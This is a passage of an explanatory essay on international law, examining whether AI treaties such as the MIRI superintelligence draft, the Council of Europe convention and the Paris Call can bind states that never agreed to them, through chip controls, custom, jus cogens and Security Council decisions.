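# When international AI rules may bind states that never agreed to them

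## What it means to bind a state that did not agree

International law has no legislature. States make most of its written rules by treaty, and a treaty generally binds only the states that have accepted it. This is a problem for agreements meant to contain a danger, since a single state that stays outside can go on doing what the others have given up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and they hold that a halt can succeed only if it extends to every country. Their draft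 therefore includes measures against states that never joined, ranging from refusing to sell them computer chips to military strikes. They conceded on publication that governments lacked the will to adopt it. The draft raises the much older question of when some states may restrain others that never agreed to the restraint.

### How a state becomes a party

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. An agreement that fits this definition is a treaty even if it is called a "protocol" or a "pact".

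Once negotiators have settled a treaty's text, states usually begin by signing it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, treaties with many members usually provide for signature "subject to ratification". A state that signs on those terms takes on none of the treaty's positive duties. It signals that it intends to proceed toward ratification, and in the meantime it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not become a party.

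A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a formal instrument, and the state deposits it with whoever keeps the treaty, often the UN Secretary-General. A vote in the national parliament, which newspapers also call ratification, does not by itself commit the state towards other states. A state that never signed can often join in one step, called accession. The interval between signing and ratifying is deliberate. According to the commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), which became the basis of the Vienna Convention, procedures such as ratification let governments reflect fully before they decide whether to join, and let them meet their own constitutional requirements. So a state that signs but does not ratify has not broken a promise to join.

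A party is a state that has accepted a treaty as binding and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a non-party, or a "third State" in the language of the Vienna Convention. A non-party may have had no seat at the negotiations, may have signed but never ratified, or may have joined and later withdrawn. These histories could well affect what each state can fairly complain of, but Article 34 of the Convention protects them all, because under it a treaty gives a third state neither duties nor rights unless that state agrees.

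Without this third-party rule, two states could make law for a third simply by agreeing with each other. The arbitrator Max Huber applied the rule in 1928 to a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over the island of Palmas, near the Philippines. The United States derived its claim from Spain, which had made treaties in which other powers recognised its sovereignty over the Philippines. Huber held that those treaties could not bind the Netherlands. Lawyers rarely contest the principle. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a scholarly commentary on the matching rule in a later convention on the treaties of international organisations, reports that the drafters argued little over the rule's content but a good deal over its consequences and its exceptions, such as the possibility that a treaty rule becomes customary law.

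### Four ways of binding an outsider

To a treaty lawyer, "binding" a state means putting it under a legal duty. When governments complain that rules made by others bind them, they usually use the word more broadly, to mean that the rules restrict what they or their citizens can do in practice. This broader sense covers four different things, and Article 34 directly forbids only imposing a legal duty.

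If a treaty could place a duty on an outside state, that state would break the law by ignoring it, and the parties could demand that it stop and make amends. The limit on AI training in the draft by Scher and colleagues binds only the parties. It begins with the words "Each Party agrees", so a government that never joined does not violate it by letting a company exceed the limit.

Rules can bind an outsider's nationals and companies without binding the outsider itself. A state has jurisdiction over people on its territory, whatever their nationality, meaning the legal power to make rules for them, judge them and enforce the rules against them. A Norwegian who speeds in France pays a French fine, but this does not mean that Norway has accepted the French highway code. Treaties can build on the same power. The International Criminal Court, for example, issued a warrant for Russia's president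 over alleged crimes in Ukraine (Verfassungsblog, *Why the International Criminal Court’s Jurisdiction Doctrinally Attaches to Israeli and Russian Nationals*, 2024), although Russia is not a party to the court's treaty.

States can also set conditions on access to their goods and markets. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which kept nuclear materials, munitions and industrial goods such as semiconductors from the Communist bloc. The Soviet Union had no obligations under CoCom, but it could not buy these goods because the restrictions applied to the sellers. In *International law and advanced AI*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Baker (2024) cites CoCom as a possible model for an agreement on AI chips and notes that members could withhold chips from states that do not take part.

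The remaining way to bind a state that did not agree is force. NATO members have promised to defend one another, with an attacker outside the alliance in mind. Such an attacker would violate the general prohibition of aggression, which binds it even if it has promised NATO nothing. Scher and colleagues reason similarly. Their draft allows "Protective Actions", last-resort measures that include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes, against any state or other actor that is developing superintelligence, "whether a Party or a non-Party". They justify these measures as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Some of the precedents they list fit outsiders less well than NATO does. For example, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had duties as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

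These distinctions matter legally, even though they may make little practical difference to the government under pressure. If its companies cannot buy chips, its engineers risk arrest abroad and foreign aircraft may destroy its data centres, it will probably stop, much as if it had signed. But each measure still needs a legal basis, and the parties cannot give themselves new rights against an outsider by agreeing among themselves. A duty on the outsider to tolerate a blockade or an air strike would itself be an obligation that it never accepted. The parties can do to it only what they were already entitled to do: apply their own law on their own territory, keep their own goods (unless they have promised in another treaty to sell them), and use force where general international law permits it.

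In one clause of the superintelligence draft, the parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as an act of aggression. This stops them from objecting to one another's strikes, but a non-party keeps whatever right it had under the UN Charter not to be attacked. A measure can therefore be consistent with Article 34 and still be unlawful for another reason.

### Three cases

To compare these measures, suppose that a coalition has adopted the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which prohibits training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, and their total roughly measures the scale of a training run. The cap is low; training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because, they say, nobody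 knows at what scale models become dangerous.

State N has not joined the coalition. Its government thinks the cap needlessly strict. Developer D, a company from N, trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, five times the cap and about the scale of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. D might do so in any of these circumstances:

- Case A: D trains the model in a data centre on the territory of a party.
- Case B: D trains the model in N, on chips that it bought from parties.
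- Case C: D trains the model in N, on chips made in N, and has no customers abroad.

The coalition's legal position is strongest in case A. Under the draft, each party must prevent any "entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the cap. A foreign company that uses a data centre in a party's territory is such an entity, even if its engineers sit in N and rent the chips over a network. Baker expects binding AI rules to reach private companies mainly through the domestic law of the states that accept them. D is then subject to the host country's law, like any other customer of the data centre, and N acquires no duty.

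In case B, no party controls the territory, but the parties control the supply of AI chips. The draft sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of these chips and chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement. Refusing new sales does not remove the chips D already has, but it matters within a few years because AI chips have a short working life. The parties could also close their markets to D if it sells its services abroad.

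Case C removes all of these connections. D is on no other state's territory, needs no foreign goods and sells to nobody outside N. The coalition would have to find a legal duty that N already owes, use force, or leave D alone. The case is close to hypothetical for now. Scher and colleagues point out that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips, and that another, TSMC, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, though they add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Case C is still worth keeping because only a risk crosses N's border, and N and the coalition disagree about how large that risk is.

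### Legality, legitimacy and the right to rule

Suppose the coalition strikes D's data centre in case C. The strike raises questions of legality, legitimacy and perceived legitimacy, and the answers can differ. Legality is whether the strike was lawful under the UN Charter and other international law. Legitimacy is whether the coalition had any right to set a limit for N and enforce it. Perceived legitimacy is whether governments and publics around the world believe it had that right.

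In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the political theorists Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as the right to rule. Ruling, for them, includes issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience, so a coalition that rations chips is ruling even if it never uses military force. An institution has perceived legitimacy, or legitimacy "in the sociological sense", when people widely believe that it has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane observe that disputes over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are not about what most people think of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) makes the same distinction between a normative and a descriptive concept.

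The World Trade Organization also shows why legality does not settle whether an institution has a right to rule. Its members joined by lawful consent. Yet, as Buchanan and Keohane note, a state has to belong to take part effectively in the world economy, and membership means accepting many intrusive rules. For the same reason, one could question whether an AI coalition that offered chips only to members had a right to rule the states that joined, let alone those that did not.

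Writers on AI governance sometimes switch between the two senses of legitimacy without saying so. Baker argues that a broad group of states should have a voice in designing any regime, because harms from AI will not stay within the few countries that build it. This is an argument about who has a right to make the rules. He also warns that a regime without such a voice would lack "global legitimacy", which could shorten its life and discourage other states from joining. Both claims may be true, but the second predicts how states will behave, which depends on what governments come to believe, so it needs different evidence from the first.

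A right to rule also differs from a justification for a single coercive act. A passer-by who wrestles the car keys from a drunk driver may be fully justified, but she does not gain authority over the driver, who has no reason to obey if she then tells him what to drink next weekend. Buchanan and Keohane say that a right to rule gives people "content-independent" reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, which hold whether or not they think well of the particular rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules, for example, has such a reason to follow even the silly ones.

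The difference has practical consequences for N. Under the superintelligence draft, the head of the technical body can change the cap immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The new cap lasts thirty days unless the coalition's Executive Council, which begins with the United States and China as its only members, extends it. If the coalition has a right to rule N, N has some reason to respect the new cap even when it thinks the cap is wrong. N has no such reason if the coalition is justified only in stopping one dangerous training run, and the coalition must then justify any later intervention on the facts of that run. A strike in case C could in principle be defensible even if the cap has no authority over N.

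A right to make rules also does not automatically include a right to enforce them with military force. Buchanan and Keohane developed their account of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. They set aside a stronger conception, familiar from theories of the state, on which a legitimate institution is also justified in using coercion to secure compliance. They thought it too demanding for global institutions, which "generally do not wield coercive power". A coalition that could take Protective Actions would wield a great deal of coercive power. Even if it met their standard for making rules, it would still owe N a separate justification for the strike.

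## What existing and proposed AI agreements do to outsiders

As of the end of 2026, no international agreement on AI places a duty on a state that has not accepted it. Existing agreements require fairly little even of their members. Measures aimed at outsiders appear mainly in researchers' proposals, which differ considerably in how far they go.

### What governments have agreed

The main treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, but countries outside Europe can also join the convention. Parties must ensure that AI systems, especially those that public authorities use, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit the size of the models anyone may train,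 and it does not cover national defence. A state takes on duties under the convention by ratifying it, so State N would have none. But if developer D did business on a party's territory, it would have to follow any domestic law that party had passed to implement the convention.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is newer and legally weaker. Governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. It is a political declaration, which nobody ratifies. The signers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most advanced ones), publish the non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down, even during training, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms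 sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that the signers set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

The lists of signers differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one of the companies, Sakana AI. The Call stayed open to new endorsements. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that by 23 November Macron was citing 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

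When Stanciuc reported on the meeting, the United States and China had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part in the discussions. Among American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed, but Google and Meta had not. The Call therefore reaches some nationals of a state that stayed out, but only those that agreed to it.

In a video message to a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Macron argued that accepting the Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted small countries to have similar power as customers. She said that a government buying access to a model should be able to cut it off in an emergency, and that this had to be "a condition of the sale". Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, went further on behalf of the Future of Life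 Institute, a think tank, and urged every country to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. All these proposals rely on a state's control over its own market, and none would put a duty on another state.

At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, which he wanted member states to develop within a year and back with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His outline includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable. So far this is a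 request, and if states turn it into a treaty, N can decline to ratify it.

Guterres also said that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body that represents the whole world. He pointed out that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. Inviting many countries may well give a framework a better claim to respect, but it does not change the third-party rule.

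The United States may prove to be the most important outsider. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) described a call by more than 20 leaders for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution. That same week, according to Aguirre, President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Trump did bring AI executives together in September to sign an agreement, but The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) described it as focused mainly on self-regulation. If these positions hold, a coalition of middle-sized states might face a holdout that has the leading AI companies. Discussions of non-parties tend to imagine the reverse, with a small holdout facing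 a coalition of great powers.

### What parties to the superintelligence draft accept

Scher and colleagues assume the reverse, that the United States and China lead. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. If those figures are roughly right, an agreement that restrained only its parties would do little more than delay superintelligence, which is why so much of the draft concerns outsiders.

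What outsiders would face depends on what the parties have given up. The cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is the upper of two thresholds, and the draft treats training runs differently according to their size:

- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the coalition.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the party must report the run beforehand and open the code and data to the coalition's technical body. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must both approve it in writing.
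- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the draft bans the run, although the technical body may make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology.

A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to post-training, which means further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the main cap, and many of their developers had released them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, so they try to limit how much people can improve them.

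Counting operations from outside is hard, so the draft also controls chips. It measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. A party must place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that it has declared to the technical body and that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

The number 16 is based on how fast the chips run. One H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that speed, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes around a week and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes two years. Developer D's model, at 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would take ten years. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could in theory be used to break the cap, but only very slowly.

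Parties would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register the chips. After that, they would need the technical body's approval to move AI chips, even within their own borders. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because these let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. A state that gives up this much has an obvious interest in preventing its neighbours from gaining an advantage by staying out.

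### What the draft does to states that stay out

Under the general policy in Article I, each party "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. The article also allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and chipmaking facilities that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The draft excludes non-parties "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

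Taken literally, Article I limits what every state in the world may own. Under the third-party rule, however, it binds only the parties, so N breaks no law by owning a hundred thousand chips. Article I can still require the parties to withhold chips from N and not to obstruct one another's measures against it. This matters to N because a friendly neighbour that joined the coalition would no longer be free to supply it or obstruct those measures.

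Scher and colleagues chose this wording deliberately, because they think a promise not to help other states would be too weak. They modelled the article on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help other states acquire them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and built nuclear weapons. In the view of Scher and colleagues, the world survived those failures but could not survive a single failure with superintelligence.

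Article VI restricts trade through a presumption against selling chips and chipmaking machines to non-parties. Article V's procedure for approving chip transfers across borders fits this policy, because it mentions only a "sending" and a "receiving" party and so provides no route for a shipment to a state like N. The paper also expects the coalition to use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans.

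Article X deals with intelligence, including intelligence about non-parties. Inspectors can enter a party's data centres because the party has agreed to let them in, but they have no such right in N, so the coalition would have to watch N from outside. The draft's definition of permitted surveillance covers satellites, intercepted signals and cyber methods, and Scher and colleagues also mention supply-chain records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. This surveillance would supply the evidence on which the coalition would decide whether to sanction or attack N, but it does not bind N to anything, so it is not one of the four ways of binding an outsider.

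The coalition would read that evidence in light of a definition in Article II. If AI development breaks the draft's limits and the technical body has not authorised it, the parties must assume that its aim is superintelligence. D's training run would therefore count as an attempt to build a superintelligence, even though it is about the size of the one behind gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI gave away in 2025 and that nobody took for a superintelligence. N's lawyers could reply that D had broken no limit, because the limits apply only to parties. But the definition makes no exception for non-parties, and such an exception would leave it of little use to the coalition. The presumption therefore puts the burden of proof on N, which never accepted the procedure and has no established way to rebut the presumption. The coalition could then turn to Protective Actions, for which Article XII sets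 the conditions.

Some outsiders might choose to take on the duties. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make it awkward for China to accept it as a party. Taiwan is also not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest following this precedent for AI. Doing so would raise none of the difficulties of Article I, because Taiwan would have agreed.

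### Changing the rules and leaving

States that join do not all have an equal say. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, decides by consensus, and each member can veto what the technical body does. The Council may invite other parties to its debates, but they cannot vote. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could change the rules quickly, though they expect other powerful states to be admitted.

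Under Article XIV, only the Council can amend the agreement. A treaty amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise, and this one would. Suppose N joins on the understanding that the cap is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the Council later lowers it permanently to 10<sup>23</sup>. N is then bound by a limit it never approved. It could not invoke the third-party rule, because it accepted the amendment procedure when it joined. Politically, though, N's position would look rather like an outsider's, since two other governments would be writing its rules.

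Article XV lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice. During that year it must give up the hardware that would let it train dangerous models, and afterwards it remains exposed to Protective Actions. These terms respond to an obvious worry, since North Korea was once a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and now has nuclear weapons. But they would leave a state that withdrew worse off than one that had never joined, which keeps the chips it already has. The coalition wants states to join, yet a government that was unsure about the agreement might decide it was safest to stay out from the beginning.

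### Two other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier and much shorter draft treaty, written while Miotti was at Conjecture, an AI company. It has the same upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with regulation starting at 10<sup>21</sup>, but it treats outsiders very differently. The substantive duties fall on "State Parties", any state may sign, and the preamble only urges all states to cooperate. Parties undertake to work towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, whereas Scher and colleagues would reserve supervised AI infrastructure for members. All the parties would review the cap at a yearly conference until they set up an agency to adjust it.

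Two of the treaty's clauses would still affect N. Parties must prohibit the "possession and use" of any model above the cap, as well as its development, and the clause makes no exception for models trained abroad. D could train its model in N without breaking the treaty, but nobody in a party's territory could lawfully use it. Parties must also report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI, and this duty is not limited to suspects on their own territory. Miotti leaves the hard decision about a non-party to an institution whose powers come from the UN Charter, which N has presumably accepted as a UN member.

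Trager and colleagues proposed a third design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would examine how each jurisdiction regulates civilian AI and certify the jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, whose rules met an agreed standard. Participating states would then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. The proposal borrows from the international regimes for aviation, shipping and money laundering, under which everyone based in a state with poor rules can lose business.

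Certifying states puts pressure on governments, which are the only bodies that can regulate every developer in a country. But if N failed to get a certificate, its most careful developer would lose foreign customers along with its most reckless one, and could do nothing about it except lobby the government.

### The agreements compared

The table sorts these instruments by the four ways of binding an outsider. None places a legal duty on a non-party, and they differ mainly in the last two columns.

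| Agreement or proposal | Legal duty on a non-party | Reach over its nationals and companies | Conditions on goods and markets | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None | On a party's territory, through domestic law | None | None |
| Paris Call | None | Companies that signed, by their own promise | None so far; Macron has proposed market access | None |
| UN framework | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet |
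| Draft by Scher and colleagues | None, despite the wording of Article I | On a party's territory | No chips or chipmaking machines for non-parties; sanctions | Protective Actions |
| Draft by Miotti | None | On a party's territory | No use of models above the cap, wherever trained | None; reports to the Security Council |
| Proposal by Trager and colleagues | None | On the territory of certified states | Import bans; possible export controls on chips | None |

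In case A, where D trains its model on a party's territory, both drafts with a cap require the host to stop the run. Under the certification scheme, the host would apply the standard it was certified for, which might not include a cap.

The proposals differ in case B, where D trains in N on chips bought from parties. Scher and colleagues would cut off further chip supplies. Trager and colleagues would let states do that too, and would also ban imports from D if N had no certificate. Miotti would bar the finished model from the parties' territory, but the treaty's main obligations would not stop a party from selling D the chips. A company that cares about foreign customers might fear the import ban most, while a government laboratory with no customers would care only about access to chips.

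The certification scheme cannot work in Case C, because D uses home-made chips and has no foreign customers, so it has nothing to lose. Under Miotti's treaty, the parties could report D to the Security Council and wait for it to act. Only Scher and colleagues provide for the coalition itself to stop D, first by putting pressure on the rest of N's economy and in the end by attacking the data centre.

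## Legal routes that bind a state without its signature

In case C, the parties have nothing to withhold from developer D, and State N breaks no law by letting D train its model. N's position would be much weaker if it already had a legal duty to stop large training runs. A state can become bound in several ways by a duty set out in a treaty it never ratified. Most of these ways still depend on some kind of consent, such as a diplomatic note, a long silence or a promise the state made decades earlier in a different treaty.

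### Acceptance in writing

The simplest route is to ask the state to accept the obligation. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates a duty for a non-party if the parties intend this and the non-party "expressly accepts that obligation in writing". A dispute between Switzerland and France shows how narrowly courts read such acceptance. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles, to which Switzerland was not a party, declared that some old arrangements on the Swiss border were out of date. Switzerland agreed in a note to give up one of them, a neutral zone in Savoy, but refused to give up the customs-free zones on the French side. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the treaty bound Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it.

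Suppose N accepts the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in this way without joining the coalition. Under Article 37, the duty can then change or end only if both N and the parties consent, unless they have agreed otherwise. N could not withdraw on its own, and the coalition could not lower the cap for N without N's consent. In this respect, N would be better protected than a party to the superintelligence draft, because parties to that draft must accept whatever amendments the Executive Council makes.

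A treaty can give rights to non-parties more easily than it can impose duties on them. Under Article 36, a non-party is presumed to agree to a right unless it indicates otherwise, although a state that uses the right must observe the conditions attached to it. A coalition could, for example, offer every country access to its safest models on condition that the country admits inspectors. If N turned the inspectors away, it would lose the access but would not break any law.

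States could already use written acceptance to bind themselves to an AI rule. This would suit a government that agrees with the cap but cannot join for political reasons, as in the arrangement suggested for Taiwan. It would not help with a government that thinks the cap is a mistake.

### Customary law

Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule will also bind outsiders as custom, which requires no written acceptance. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, which this UN body of legal experts adopted in 2018, set out two requirements for custom. There must be a general practice among states, and states must follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation (*opinio juris*). Rolling out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, one of the Commission's examples, does not create customary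 law because governments do not believe the law requires it.

A treaty rule can match custom because the treaty wrote down an existing custom, gave final shape to an emerging one, or set out a rule that states later began to follow as general law. No custom limits the size of training runs, so a treaty cap could become custom only in the third way. The International Law Commission warns against concluding too readily that this has happened.

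In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, the International Court of Justice set the conditions for a treaty rule to become custom. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had to divide the seabed by a method laid down in a convention that Germany had signed but not ratified. The Court disagreed and said that the rule must be of a kind that could serve as general law. State practice must also be extensive and virtually uniform, include the states whose interests are "specially affected", and show that states regard the rule as law.

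The cap would have trouble meeting each condition. It has exceptions, and a technical body can change the number quickly, so it looks more like an administrative setting than a general rule of law. Practice also contradicts it, since developers had trained dozens of models above the cap by mid-2025 and their governments did not regard this as illegal. A vaguer rule, such as a duty to supervise dangerous training on a state's own territory, would have a better chance of becoming custom. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) holds that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, the audits would also produce a record of what states do, which anyone arguing that a custom exists would need.

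Parties may obey the cap only because they ratified it, so even perfect compliance by them would be weak evidence that the cap is customary law. The Commission therefore gives particular weight to what non-parties do and to how parties behave towards them. But as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside whose conduct could show that the rule is custom. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, after the American judge Richard Baxter.

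It is also unclear which states AI "specially affects". The Commission says the term does not refer to a state's power, and its example from investment law includes both countries that export capital and those that receive it. *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (Sulaiman, 2025) argues that the doctrine could give the Global South a greater say. On that reading, a customary rule on AI would need support from countries that expect to be harmed by AI as well as from those that build it.

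Customary international law can form fairly quickly. The International Law Commission requires no minimum period, though it rules out "instant custom". A UN General Assembly resolution cannot create custom by itself. A state's silence can count as acceptance, but only if the state knew of the practice, had time to respond and had some reason to do so.

A state that objects to a custom while it is forming, known as a persistent objector, is exempt from the rule for as long as it keeps objecting. To qualify, N must state its objection clearly and make it known to other states, and it bears the burden of proving that it did so. These conditions are demanding, but a government that already considers the cap needlessly strict should be able to meet them. Custom is therefore more likely to bind states that never paid attention to a rule than states determined to resist it.

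### How objection kept the nuclear ban from becoming custom

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is probably the best guide to what would happen if most states banned a technology over the objections of those that have it. Parties promise never to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. A UN conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. The ban still does not bind states outside the treaty, which suggests that a large majority cannot create customary international law by voting.

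Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Weapon States React to U.N. Nuke Ban Treaty* reported that the United States, Russia, Britain and France boycotted the talks on the nuclear ban treaty. On the day of the vote, the American, British and French governments said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it", according to London CND's *UK refuses to ‘sign, ratify or ever become party to’ nuclear ban treaty*. They added that their legal obligations would not change.

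That last point follows from the third-party rule, but NATO went further. In a 2017 statement quoted by Chatham House, a London research institute, the allies refused to accept any argument that the treaty reflected customary law or contributed to its development. They returned to the subject in 2021, at their first summit after the treaty came into force. Grant (2021), in *The NATO Brussels Communiqué and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, explains that governments repeat their positions because almost anything a state does or says through its officials can affect the formation of custom. An alliance that relies on nuclear weapons therefore has good reason to put its view on record.

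If a customary ban ever emerged, these statements would help each ally claim to be a persistent objector. They have probably had a larger effect already by preventing the ban from emerging. According to the Commission, a lone objector is exempt from a rule that binds everyone else, but if a significant number of states object, there is no general practice accepted as law and therefore no rule. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1996, when it found that continuing reliance on nuclear deterrence stood in the way of a customary ban on using nuclear weapons.

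Supporters of the ban can reply that nuclear weapons specially affect the countries that suffered from nuclear tests, and that those countries' views should carry more weight. This seems right, but it isn't enough, because state practice must also be virtually uniform and the ban is about the conduct of the states that own the weapons. States without nuclear weapons cannot supply the missing practice by continuing to have none, however many of them there are.

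In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI governance*, Javadi thinks the United States, China and many European countries might refuse to sign a strict UN treaty on AI that covered military systems and private companies, as they refused to sign the nuclear ban. He would still prefer such a treaty, because its parties could then work to bring in the other states.

Whether N needs to object depends largely on who leads the coalition. If middle-sized countries adopted the cap without the United States and China, it would have roughly the same legal standing as the nuclear ban, and N would not need to lodge its own objection. If the United States and China led, as the superintelligence draft assumes, the states with the leading developers would themselves supply the practice needed to form a custom. N's objection alone would not stop that custom from forming, but it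 would still exempt N from it.

### Peremptory norms

No state can exempt itself from a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*). Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines such a norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation, and that only a later norm of the same kind can change. The International Law Commission's examples include the bans on genocide, slavery, torture and aggression.

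These norms already cover some uses of AI. The ban on genocide, for example, applies to a government that uses a language model to help commit it. They do not cover the training of models. The Commission treats a norm as peremptory only if a very large and representative majority of states accepts it, and states have not yet accepted even an ordinary legal limit on training. A cap with exceptions for medical technology would also fit poorly, because a peremptory norm by definition allows no exceptions.

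At present, peremptory norms protect N more than they restrain it. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, so if a military strike on D's data centre amounted to aggression, the coalition could not make it lawful by giving it another name in its own treaty. Whether the strike could count as self-defence is a separate question.

### Decisions of the Security Council

N has almost certainly ratified the UN Charter, as nearly every state has, and the Charter could bind it to the cap against its will. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the decisions of the fifteen-member Security Council. As *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) explains, the Council must first determine, under Article 39 in Chapter VII, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures such as economic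 sanctions under Article 41 or, if those would be inadequate, military action under Article 42. The Council's decisions override a state's other treaty obligations.

According to Marschik's *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2005), the Council tied its measures to particular conflicts until 2001. After the attacks of 11 September that year, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to act against terrorism and its financing in general, whether or not the state had any connection with the attacks. Lawyers then began to describe the Council as a legislature.

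The UN Security Council legislated again in April 2004 with *Resolution 1540*, which declares that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace. The resolution requires all states to refuse support to non-state actors that seek such weapons, pass and enforce laws against them, and control related materials through measures such as border checks and export licences. In a matter of months, the Council thus imposed duties on states that had never joined the treaties on those weapons.

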